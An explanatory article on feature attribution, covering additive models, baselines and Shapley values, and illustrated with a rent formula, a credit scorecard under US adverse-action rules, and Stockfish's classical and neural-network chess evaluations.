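# Explaining an algorithm by how much each input contributes, and where this fails as systems grow

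## What it means to say how much each input contributed

Feature attribution explains a single output of an algorithm by dividing it among the inputs. Each input gets a number, its contribution. For example, a bank can explain why it refused an application by listing how many points each answer on the form added or took off. Researchers apply the same idea to chess engines, image classifiers (where the inputs are pixels) and large language models (where they are words). For the simplest algorithms, a list of contributions leaves nothing out. A small formula shows why, and what goes wrong with other algorithms.

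### A weighted sum and its baseline

A weighted sum multiplies each input by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

Here x stands for all the input values of one case, and b is a constant. Suppose a letting agency estimates monthly rents in euros like this:

rent = 400 + 12 × floor area (m²) − 25 × distance from the centre (km) − 2 × age of the building (years)

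A flat of 70 m², 2 km out, in a 50-year-old building, comes to 400 + 840 − 50 − 100 = 1,090. The agency's average flat comes to 910. A feature is any input that the explanation treats as a unit. To account for the gap of 180, we multiply each feature's weight by the difference between this flat's value for that feature and the average flat's value.

| Feature | Weight | This flat | Average flat | Contribution |
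|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 12 | 70 | 60 | +120 |
| Distance | −25 | 2 | 6 | +100 |
| Age | −2 | 50 | 30 | −40 |

The contributions add up to 180, which is the whole gap. They must, because subtracting the formula for the average flat from the formula for this one cancels b and leaves one term for each feature, wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average value of i). Distance has a negative weight but contributes +100 because this flat is closer in than average.

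The average flat is the baseline here, the reference input against which contributions are measured. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call the property that contributions sum to the output minus the baseline output completeness. They also explain that a baseline is needed because when people blame something on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A rent formula can't be computed without a floor area, so a baseline value has to stand in for its absence. Saying that the area contributed 12 × 70 = 840 also uses a baseline, a flat of zero square metres.

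The contributions change when the same flat is compared with a newer and larger one next door (90 m², 2 km, 10 years, 1,410 euros). Area now contributes −240, age −80 and distance nothing, instead of +100, although neither the flat nor the formula has changed. Both lists are correct, but the first explains why the flat costs more than average and the second why it costs less than its neighbour. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, connect this to a finding from the social sciences that people explain an event by contrasting it with another that did not happen. They add that an average output can be an odd point of comparison, since there may be no actual case that produces it.

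The terms don't have to be straight lines for this to work. The agency could have rent rise steeply with area up to 50 m² and slowly after that. The model is additive as long as its output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. A feature's contribution is then its term at the actual value minus its term at the baseline value.

### One output, many outputs, and the world outside

A feature's contribution is defined for a single output, and it can differ greatly from the feature's importance over many cases. Suppose the agency adds a term of −300 for flats without heating, and one flat in a thousand has none. Measured against the average, heating contributes −299.70 to that flat and +0.30 to each of the others. The average size of the contribution over all flats is about 60 cents. A ranking of features by average importance would therefore put heating at the bottom, which would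 mislead the tenant of the unheated flat.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by whether they explain an individual prediction or a model's behaviour across a whole dataset, how they remove a feature, and how they turn the resulting changes into a score.

A contribution is also different from a cause in the world. Perhaps age lowers the estimate because old buildings in that city tend to lack lifts. If the owner installs a lift, the rent tenants will pay goes up, but the estimate stays the same because the building's age has not changed. If the owner instead demolishes and rebuilds, the age changes, and very likely the floor area does too. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that explanation methods commonly ignore such knock-on changes, where altering one feature alters another. An algorithm's inputs can be changed independently of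 each other, even though the things they describe often change together. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the distinction between the causal structure of a model and that of the phenomenon it is about "crucial but easily overlooked".

Contributions can mislead even someone who only wants a better score from the algorithm. Kumar and colleagues give a one-input example, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², for a population in which x follows a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1. A person with x = 1 scores 2, which is the maximum, so any change to x lowers the score. But the average score is 0, so x contributes +2, and because x is also above average, this wrongly suggests that increasing it would help. This cannot happen with a weighted sum, because each weight gives the effect of changing its input from any starting value.

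### Two inputs that only work together

Suppose the function f = x₁ AND x₂ takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. If both inputs are 1, the output is 1. How much did each input contribute to that output?

The obvious test is to remove one input, leave the other alone, and measure the change in the output, called the removal difference. Most functions need a value for every input, so removing one in practice means substituting a value, here 0. Removing either x₁ or x₂ alone lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each removal difference is therefore 1, and they add up to 2, although the output is 1.

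The test fails in the opposite direction when OR replaces AND. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, imagine asking someone who knows logic for the result of (1 OR 1), then masking the first value and asking again. The answer is still 1. It is also 1 if only the second value is masked, so by this test neither input contributed to the result.

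Interaction causes the problem in both cases. It is the part of an output that depends on several features jointly, so no sum of one-feature terms can reproduce it. For AND, switching on either x₁ or x₂ alone adds 0 and switching on both adds 1, so the entire output is interaction. For OR, switching on either input alone adds 1, but switching on both also adds only 1, so the interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

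People can leave interactions out of formulas they write by hand, but learned models tend to contain many. A learned model is a function whose weights are set by training, in which a computer runs the function on many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs fit. A neural network is a learned model made of layers of small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, then applies a simple function whose graph is not a straight line, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0. This second step creates interactions. For example, a single unit that computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 and replaces negative results with 0 is the AND function. Large networks have millions of units or more.

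### The Shapley value

Economists had run into the same difficulty with people instead of inputs. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, considers traders who own single gloves. A pair is worth a dollar and an odd glove is worth nothing. To split the dollar between a person with a left glove and a person with a right glove, he has them arrive in a random order and credits each with the value their arrival adds, averaged over all orders. Whoever arrives second completes the pair and adds the full dollar. Each person is second half the time, so each gets 50 cents.

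For features, write v(S) for the output when the features in a set S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and n is the number of features altogether. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For x₁ in the AND example there are two sets to consider. Joining the empty set adds 0, joining {x₂} adds 1, and each has weight ½. So φ₁ = ½, and likewise φ₂ = ½.

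The reason to prefer this rule over others is a theorem that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms when v is measured from the baseline output.

- Efficiency: the values add up to the output minus the baseline output. This is completeness under an older name.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- Null player: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
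- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two models, a feature's value in it is the sum of its values in the two.

(Shapley originally used three; as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry has it, he worded efficiency so that it covered null players too.)

For AND, symmetry and efficiency settle the matter by themselves: the shares are equal and sum to 1. Additivity is the axiom with the weakest claim to being obvious, and Kumar and colleagues cite game theorists who regard it as a mathematical convenience. They also show what happens without it. One could give null players zero and split the rest equally, which satisfies the other three axioms. In the rent example that rule would credit area, distance and age with 60 euros each, which is useless. The Shapley value gives back 120, 100 and −40, because in a weighted sum a feature adds the same amount whenever it arrives. Lundberg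 and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, state this result for independent features, with the average as baseline. (They print the constant that goes with it as b. For the sum to come out it must be the baseline output, 910 here and not 400.)

The formula takes a lot of computation because it runs over every set of features, and twenty features already make more than a million sets. For trained models, people therefore estimate the values, most often with a family of methods called SHAP (see "Loan decisions made by boosted trees").

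### What an equal split leaves out

One half each is a fair division of the credit for AND. As a description of AND it is poor. Compare three functions that all output 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when both are 0:

| Function | Output with one input removed | Removal differences | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

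The contributions are identical for OR, AND and the plain average, even though which one is in use matters to someone about to lose one of the inputs. A different baseline separates them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko measure against the average output over all four input combinations, which gives each input ⅛ for OR, ⅜ for AND and ¼ for the plain average. But a reader who sees only ⅜ and ⅜ cannot tell that the function is AND.

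Contribution scores reveal less when an algorithm multiplies its inputs. Kumar and colleagues find that if the features are independent and each averages zero, every feature gets an equal share of the product, whatever its value. For example, if three features have values of 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each contributes 6.67.

The split also depends on what counts as a separate feature. If someone with a second right glove joins Shapley's market, there is still only one pair to sell, but the owner of the left glove now gets 67 cents and the owners of the right gloves get 17 cents each. The combined share for right gloves falls from 50 cents to 33. Credit can shift in the same way when a model has two nearly identical inputs.

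Nor does completeness single out one answer. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zero. The Shapley value is ½ each. Their own method, integrated gradients, moves both inputs from the baseline to their final values in a straight line and credits each with the change it produces on the way. Since x₁ is the smaller throughout, it gets everything. Both answers add up to 1, and they concede that preferring one to the other "seems somewhat subjective". Even for a single method the baseline matters as much as it did for the flat. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, apply integrated gradients to the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), which for zeros and ones is AND again. From a baseline of (0, 0) each input gets half, and from (1, 0) the second gets all of it. (For the general results, see "What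 has been proved about contribution scores".)

### When the list is a full explanation

Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". A list of contributions comes close to that standard when the terms add, the inputs mean something to the reader, the baseline is agreed, and the list is short enough to read.

The rent formula meets all of these conditions once the tenant and the agency agree on which flat to compare with. Because the terms add, the tenant can use the list to work out what would change if one entry were different. The halves for AND do not allow this. The other conditions can fail even when the terms add. A weighted sum over the 10,000 pixels of a small image is additive and its contributions are exact, but few people would learn much from the entry for one pixel or read the whole list.

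Some experimental evidence supports keeping the list short. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people who saw a clear model with few features became better at predicting its outputs. They also became worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

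## A credit scorecard and the reasons given for refusal

A credit scorecard is an additive model simple enough to work out on paper. It assigns points to each answer on a loan application, and the lender approves the loan if the total reaches a pass mark. Since 1977, US law has entitled refused applicants to the specific reasons for the decision, so lenders have had to turn points into explanations.

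### How a scorecard works

The invented card below has three characteristics, the industry's word for features, though real cards usually have more. Each characteristic is divided into bands, and each band is worth a fixed number of points.

| Characteristic | Bands and points |
|---|---|
| Length of credit history | under 2 years: 5; 2 to 5 years: 20; 5 to 10 years: 35; over 10 years: 50 |
| Card use (share of credit card limits in use) | over 75%: 10; 30 to 75%: 20; under 30%: 40 |
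| Late payments in the past two years | three or more: 0; two: 15; one: 35; none: 55 |

An applicant with a three-year history, cards at 85% of their limits and one late payment scores 20 + 10 + 35 = 65. The pass mark is 90, so the lender refuses.

People choose the characteristics and usually the bands, within legal limits. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, for example, a lender may score age if the system is statistically sound, but may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. The pass mark is a business decision that each bank makes based on how much risk it will accept, according to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a guide for US bank examiners.

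The points themselves come from old loans whose outcomes the lender knows. Developers commonly use logistic regression, a statistical method that fits an additive formula to the logarithm of the odds of repayment (the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults). They then rescale the result into round numbers. Suppose that on this card every 20 points doubles the odds, and that at 90 points 16 borrowers repay for each one who defaults:

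odds of repayment = 16 × 2^((score − 90) / 20)

The applicant with 65 points then has odds of about 7 to 1, or roughly a 13% chance of default.

Because the scorecard is additive, each input's points are its exact contribution to the score. Reducing credit card use from 85% to 20% adds 30 points, regardless of the rest of the application.

The points for each input are not exact contributions to the chance of default, because that chance is a curved function of the total score. Twenty extra points lower it from 33% to 20% for a borrower with 30 points, but only from 3% to 1.5% for a borrower with 110.

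### The right to specific reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In March 1976 it added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave every refused applicant a right to a statement of reasons, starting a year later. The statement must give the specific reasons for the refusal. The lender can send it automatically or tell applicants that they may ask for it.

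*Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve journal Consumer Compliance Outlook, recounts the two purposes the Senate report gave for the 1976 change. The first was to make lenders less inclined to discriminate, since they would know they had to explain themselves. The second was to tell applicants why their credit standing falls short, for instance because they changed jobs recently or already owe too much.

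The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, called Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took them over in 2011. The section on refusals, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score, or that the lender followed its internal standards, is not enough.

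The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds further requirements. Lenders that use a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and must cite every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. They don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

A lender is also not allowed to tick merely the closest item on a standard list. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002 — Sample Notification Forms* gives the example of a lender that considers references only from banks and similar institutions. That lender should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would describe a factor it doesn't use. These rules amount to a legal requirement that explanations be what researchers call faithful, meaning that they match what the model computes, whether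 or not they persuade anyone.

An applicant's points alone don't settle which characteristics on a scorecard are the principal reasons for refusal. On the card above, the refused applicant earned 20, 10 and 35 points. Measured from zero, all three characteristics count in the applicant's favour, so none is a reason for refusal. To find a reason, the lender needs a different baseline.

In 1982 the Federal Reserve Board issued an interpretation of Regulation B, effective in April 1983, that approved two methods for choosing which reasons to give an applicant who is refused credit. The current commentary still includes both. A lender may pick the characteristics on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", or it may make the same comparison with the average of all applicants. The CFPB also accepts any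 other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one.

### One refusal with two main reasons

Suppose applicants who barely passed average 30 points for length of history, 25 for card use and 40 for late payments, while all applicants average 38, 22 and 50.

| Characteristic | This applicant | Just-passing average | Shortfall | All-applicant average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
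| Length of history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 38 | 18 |
| Card use | 10 | 25 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Late payments | 35 | 40 | 5 | 50 | 15 |
| Total | 65 | 95 | 30 | 110 | 45 |

Card use is the applicant's main problem in a comparison with people who just passed, but it comes last in a comparison with all applicants, where the main problem is length of history. The regulation allows either answer, and both lists satisfy completeness, as the bottom row shows.

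As with the rent formula, these differences from an average are Shapley values, but with the sign reversed. Lenders were therefore sending out explanations based on Shapley values decades before the SHAP paper recommended them for machine learning. The disagreement in the table is not caused by approximation or by a model too complicated to understand.

The change in ranking comes entirely from the difference between the two averages. Moving from the just-passing baseline to the all-applicant one adds 8 points to every applicant's shortfall for length of history, subtracts 3 from the shortfall for card use and adds 10 to the one for late payments. Card use therefore loses 11 points relative to length of history and 13 relative to late payments. If card use was the main reason but led length of history by less than 11 points, or late payments by less than 13, the main reason changes.

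A lender whose scorecard has only three characteristics could list them all in the refusal letter. When the scorecard has a dozen and the letter has room for four, the choice of baseline can determine which ones the applicant is told about.

There is a case for each baseline. The just-passing average suits an applicant who asks why the lender refused them and approved someone else, since the people nearest to the line are the natural comparison. The all-applicant average can produce odd reasons. A second applicant who differs from the first only in having a six-year history scores 35 + 10 + 35 = 80 and is also refused. Their 35 points for history are 3 below the average for all applicants, so the letter could cite length of history, even though those points are 5 above the average for applicants who just passed.

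But the just-passing average changes whenever the bank changes its pass mark. Suppose the bank raises the mark to 105, and the applicants just above it average 36, 25 and 48. The first applicant's shortfalls are now 16, 15 and 13. The main reason for refusal has changed from card use to length of history, although the applicant's record and the scorecard's points are the same. The all-applicant average doesn't depend on the pass mark, though it will change if the bank starts to attract different customers.

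The sample letter for scorecard refusals in the CFPB's appendix fits the all-applicant baseline better, because it introduces the list as the reasons the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants".

That wording is also accurate because both methods explain only the score, not the refusal. The refusal is a yes-or-no output that depends on all the characteristics jointly. With the pass mark back at 90, raising the first applicant's points on any one characteristic to the just-passing average brings the total to 75, 80 or 70, depending on the characteristic. The lender still refuses in every case, so each removal difference is zero, as it was for OR.

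Applying the Shapley value to the decision itself gives yet another answer. With the just-passing averages, raising length of history and card use together brings the total to exactly 90. No other pair reaches 90, so those two characteristics share the refusal equally and late payments get none of it. With the all-applicant averages, any two of the three characteristics are enough, so each gets a third. A lender explaining its decision has to choose which output to explain as well as which baseline to use.

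### What the letter leaves out

A lender doesn't have to give the applicant any of the numbers above, or even say how a listed factor counted against them. The CFPB's commentary allows "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence", and most people can guess what that means. But an applicant who reads "type of occupation", one of the four reasons in the sample letter, can't tell which occupations score better.

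The refusal letter also leaves out how many points the applicant lost for each reason, so someone who missed the pass mark by one point can get the same letter as someone who missed it by sixty.

The letter also doesn't explain why a characteristic earns the points it does. The commentary's example is "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if it was an actual reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender may not know either, because logistic regression shows whether people with older cars default more or less often than others, but not why.

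The points a scorecard gives for one characteristic also depend on which others it includes. If people who run their credit cards up to the limit also tend to pay late, a scorecard that doesn't ask about late payments would probably give more weight to card use, because card use would also be a proxy for late payment. An applicant refused for "card use" under that scorecard might have lost points partly because other people with high card use paid late.

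For many applicants, the most useful thing to know is what would get them approved. The lender can work this out from the scorecard in a minute. If the first applicant pays their credit cards down to 60% of the limits, the total rises to 75, which is still too low for approval. If they pay them down to below 30%, the total rises to 95 and the lender approves.

The applicant can lengthen their credit history only by waiting. Reaching five years adds just 15 points, for a total of 80, but by then the late payment will have dropped out of the two-year window, which adds another 20. So waiting a little over two years, with no new late payments, also leads to approval, at 100 points.

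None of this follows from a list of reasons. A letter based on the all-applicant average would put length of history first, and the applicant might well conclude that they could only wait. A letter based on the just-passing average happens to point to the quickest remedy, but only because people can change their card use. If the largest shortfall had been in length of history, the second letter would have been no more helpful than the first.

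According to Consumer Compliance Outlook, some participants at an October 2020 CFPB event on improving refusal notices proposed telling applicants how to improve their chances of approval. The commentary still requires only the factors behind the refusal.

Many scorecards have a separate band for a missing answer, with its own points, so a blank on the form contributes to the total like any other answer. A blank is not the same as the average that a lender substitutes for a characteristic when calculating a shortfall. If a form has gaps but contains enough information for a decision, and the lender refuses the application, then under the CFPB's commentary on Regulation B the lender cannot cite the missing information as the reason.

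Some banks use a score from a credit bureau, which collects people's borrowing records, as a single characteristic on their own scorecards. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a bank to disclose such a score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them).

According to the commentary, disclosing those factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for refusing. If the bank refused because of overdue debts in the applicant's credit history, it has to say so. This is sensible because the factor that most lowered the bureau's score may have lowered the bank's total only slightly.

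### Complex algorithms and the rules since 2022

A lender with a scorecard can always give its reasons for refusing someone, because the contributions are printed on the card. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concludes that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons whatever technology they use. A lender may not use an algorithm so complex that it cannot give those reasons, and failing to understand its own methods is no defence.

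In a footnote, the CFPB discussed post-hoc explanations, which are computed for a finished model instead of being read off its formula. It observed that these only approximate the model, that a lender must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, and that this may be impossible with some models. (For how lenders produce reasons from such models, see "Loan decisions made by boosted trees.") A later circular, 2023-03, covered the proper use of the sample forms.

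The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The agency withdrew 67 documents that day and gave three general reasons in the Federal Register (2025). It now wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was also cutting back enforcement, so it needed less guidance. Finally, it did not think anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

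The withdrawal notice contains no specific objection to either circular on refusal reasons. It does include a general complaint that much of the guidance went beyond the statutes, and it singles out a 2023 opinion about fees for information requests. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, therefore slightly overstates the case in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) when it says that the notice does not question the content of any of the documents.

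The legal duty still applies without the circulars, which were guidance. Circular 2022-03 based its conclusion on the act, Regulation B and the official commentary, all of which remain in force and make no exception for complicated models. Lenders and applicants have lost the agency's explicit statement that there is no such exception, along with its warning about unverified approximations. The agency also said in its Federal Register notice that it would not prioritize enforcing withdrawn guidance during its review.

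The CFPB issued two rules amending Regulation B in 2026, which its *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises. Neither changed the section on refusals. The May 1 rule removes the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report about small-business loans, but this reporting is separate from what lenders tell applicants.

The rule of April 22, in effect since July 21, is more relevant to the purpose of giving reasons. It provides that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, where a policy that is neutral on its face disadvantages one group more than another. If a refusal letter lists a characteristic that has this effect, the effect alone is no longer grounds for a claim under the amended regulation, although the Fair Housing Act and some state laws may still allow one.

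The CFPB found that the April rule creates no new disclosure requirements, disagreeing with a commenter who expected it to change refusal notices. The agency predicted that lenders might experiment more with automated decisions and adopt new modelling techniques that use additional data. Lenders would have to explain refusals made this way under the same section of Regulation B that applies to a scorecard.

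## A chess engine's evaluation, from written rules to a neural network

Stockfish is a free chess engine that plays better than any human. For years it scored positions much as a lender scores loan applicants. Its developers listed the features that matter in a position and gave each a value, and the engine added up the values. Users could print the whole list. Between 2020 and 2023, a neural network replaced this formula. The engine became much stronger, but users no longer have an equally complete explanation of its scores.

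The score comes from the part of the engine called the evaluation, which takes the board as it stands and returns a number in pawns, positive if White is better. Another part, the search, tries out moves and replies, calling the evaluation on the positions it reaches.

### Terms written by hand

The old formula, which developers call the classical evaluation, has 13 terms. Material is the value of the pieces, adjusted for the squares they stand on. Mobility depends on how many safe squares each piece can move to. Other terms cover king safety, threats and passed pawns. A passed pawn has no enemy pawn ahead of it on its own column or a neighbouring one.

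Every term has a middlegame value and an endgame value. In Stockfish's source code from 2022, a passed pawn on its starting square earns a basic bonus of 0.01 of a pawn in the middlegame and 0.18 in the endgame. One step from promotion it earns 1.37 and 1.29. The engine adds up each column separately and blends the totals:

score = p × middlegame total + (1 − p) × endgame total

The weight p falls gradually from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Tapered Eval*, blending is meant to stop the score from jumping when the game changes phase.

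A University of Vermont course page shows the middlegame formula as eleven lines that are added together, most of them White's value for some term minus Black's. The last line, "winnable", takes the sum of the other lines as an input and corrects the score for how hard the position is to win, so it is an interaction term written as a separate line.

Inputs also interact within individual terms. For king safety, the code adds up signs of danger, such as enemy pieces that attack the area around the king, and squares the total. A danger total of 1,000 lowers the middlegame evaluation by 1.17 pawns, and a total of 2,000 lowers it by 4.69. If two attackers contribute 1,000 each, there is no simple way to divide the 4.69 between them. Mobility has its own line, but it also counts toward the danger total.

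The classical evaluation is therefore a sum over chess ideas, not over pieces, and the list of terms accounts for the whole score. Trying to work out how much a particular knight contributed leads to the same difficulty as with AND.

### One position, scored twice

Stockfish's "eval" command printed the formula's terms for any position. In June 2021 the programmer Tomasz Sobczyk extended it to cover the neural network, which the engine had begun to use alongside the formula. Next Chess Move (NCM), a site that tests development versions of Stockfish, reproduces his description of the change in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021). The description includes the full output for one position with Black to move. In that position, each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight, and White has five pawns to Black's six.

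| Term (White minus Black) | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Imbalance (piece combinations) | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Pawns | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Knights | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Bishops | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| Rooks | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Queens | +0.27 | +0.07 |
| Mobility | +0.83 | +1.10 |
| King safety | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Threats | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| Passed pawns | −0.79 | −0.82 |
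| Space | +0.37 | 0.00 |
| Winnable | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Total | −1.03 | −2.14 |

The columns add up, except for a rounding error of 0.01 in the first. Apart from pawns, only two knights have been captured, so p is about 0.98 and the blend comes to −1.06. The code then rounds towards zero in steps of about 0.08, which gives the printed score of −1.00. A chess player can follow, and dispute, the reasoning that White's pieces have more freedom but not enough to make up for the missing pawn and Black's two passed pawns.

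The neural network's score for the same position is +1.54.

### Taking pieces off the board

The network is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", and Stockfish's developers adopted it in August 2020 from engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to Stockfish's announcement, they trained it on millions of positions scored by searches of moderate depth. The network's static score therefore reflects some looking ahead.

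The neural network's inputs encode only where the pieces are. The first version had 41,024 inputs, nearly all zero at any one time, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*. Each input represented a combination such as "king on g1 and black knight on d4", and one was switched on for every piece other than the kings. No input or layer corresponded to king safety or mobility, so the command had no such terms to print.

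The 2021 network's output is the sum of two parts. One part skips most of the layers and is a plain sum of learned piece values, which the command labels "material". The command labels the rest "positional". For White, material was −0.57 and positional was +2.12. The material figure is roughly in line with the classical evaluation, which also has White behind on material. Everything else comes to −0.30 in the classical middlegame column but +2.12 in the network, and the command doesn't break down the +2.12 any further.

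Sobczyk instead added each piece's removal difference. To calculate it, the command takes the piece off the board, runs the network again, records the change in the score and puts the piece back.

| | White's pieces | Black's pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | +12.4 | −5.04 |
| Rooks | +6.03, +4.81 | −4.02, −3.89 |
| Bishops | +4.79, +4.54 | −3.32, −1.62 |
| Knight | +3.71 | −4.82 |
| Pawns | +2.33, +1.54, +1.16, +0.55, +0.50 | −1.81, −1.19, −0.91, −0.84, +0.12, +1.17 |
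| Sum | +42.36 | −26.17 |

The 23 numbers add up to +16.19, which is more than ten times too large. If the network were additive in the pieces, they would add up to about +1.54, because a board with only the two kings is level. (The engine rescaled the network's output before using it, to +2.38 here, which is still far below the sum.) Pieces on the same side depend on each other, so removing one also makes others less effective, and the sum counts that loss again when those others are removed. White's queen is worth 12.4 pawns by this measure, far more than the nine that beginners learn.

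Two black pawns have positive values, meaning that they help White. The pawn on h4, at +1.17, stands between Black's own rook on h5 and White's king on h1, so without it the rook would be attacking the king. The pawn on e5, at +0.12, similarly blocks Black's bishop on g7. But the pawn on h4 is also one of the two passed pawns for which the classical list gives Black a bonus. The classical formula can count both effects separately, under passed pawns and rook mobility, whereas a removal difference gives only the net effect.

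The number for h4, however, comes from a position that the rules of chess make impossible. Without that pawn, White's king is in check on Black's turn to move. Removing Black's bishop from e8 leaves Black's king in check. That position is legal, but the eval command doesn't score positions with a king in check when a user enters them. The piece-removal routine doesn't test for this. In a copy of Stockfish's code from 2026, the routine still lacks this test and skips only the kings.

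Users have struggled to use the numbers. PrettyHardy, in *piece values NNUE of Stockfish 15.1*, a thread on chess.com, hoped to turn them into a free chess coach. In the starting position, White's pawn on h2 had a value of −0.17, and PrettyHardy asked whether that meant White should give it away. The reply was that losing the pawn would help, because it would open the column for an attack. PrettyHardy later decided that the queen's value, at least, made no sense for choosing moves.

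### Shapley values for two rooks and a queen

The Shapley value repairs the sum by averaging over all orders in which the pieces could be added. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, applies it to Stockfish 17.1, and one of his examples is small enough to work out by hand. White has rooks on e4 and e3, Black has a queen on c6, and White is to move. He converts the engine's scores into a chance of winning for White, with a draw counted as 50%. Three pieces besides the kings make eight possible positions:

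| Pieces on the board besides the kings | White's chance |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Rook e4 | 98.3% |
| Rook e3 | 98.0% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Rook e4 and queen | 27.7% |
| Rook e3 and queen | 28.3% |
| All three | 50% |

The rook on e4 adds 48.3 points if it arrives first, which happens in a third of all orders. It adds 1.7 if it joins only the other rook and 26.0 if it joins only the queen, each in a sixth of the orders. Arriving last, in the remaining third, it adds 21.7. Its Shapley value is

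48.3/3 + 1.7/6 + 26.0/6 + 21.7/3 = 27.95 points, or about +0.28.

The same calculation gives +0.281 for the rook on e3 and −0.5605 for the queen. The three values add up to exactly 0, which is the difference between the position (50%) and the bare kings (50%). The plain removal differences are +0.217, +0.223 and −0.497, which add up to −0.057.

Spinnato comments that the rooks exactly offset the queen, but completeness guarantees this for any drawn position. The values also don't reflect a pin that a player would notice at once. The rook on e4 cannot move without exposing its king to the queen, while the rook on e3 is free, yet the two rooks' Shapley values differ by less than 0.002.

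In other examples the method picks out features that players would recognise. A black rook hemmed in by pawns contributes 0.32 to Black's side, while a free white rook contributes 0.56 to White's. In a position where a white bishop pins Black's queen, the queen contributes less than the rook beside it. Spinnato compares Stockfish with Leela, an engine built around a different neural network, on a position from a 2018 game. Stockfish's values are +0.41 for a white rook and −0.30 for Black's queen, and Leela's are +0.35 and −0.35. He chose the examples himself, and he leaves it to later work to test whether such explanations help people learn chess.

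### What it means for a piece to be absent

A lender can substitute an average for a missing characteristic, but a chess piece has no average to substitute, so the chess methods leave its square empty. Many of the resulting positions could not arise in a game. When a position is illegal, Spinnato switches the side to move. If the engine still rejects the position, he counts it as a draw.

This can matter a lot when a piece is pinned. In the example with Black's pinned queen, it is White's move, and removing the queen exposes Black's king to the bishop. Every position with the bishop but without the queen is therefore illegal with White to move, so the average uses the score with Black to move instead. As a result, the queen's value partly reflects the change of turn.

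The method can't remove the kings from the board, so it never gives them a value. Spinnato's example is a 2015 game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, in which the best move was a quiet king move. The method credits the queen, the rooks and various pawns, but not the king.

Spinnato also divides up a different kind of score. Sobczyk's routine, used by the eval command, runs the network once on each altered board. Spinnato runs a search with the whole engine, so a piece's contribution also reflects the moves the engine finds once the piece is gone. One white pawn counts in Black's favour because White could force checkmate in several of the positions without it. This may be closer to what a player means by a piece's importance, but it explains a different function from the network's evaluation. Spinnato also allows five seconds for the real position and a tenth of a second for each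 altered one, so part of a contribution could come from the difference in search time.

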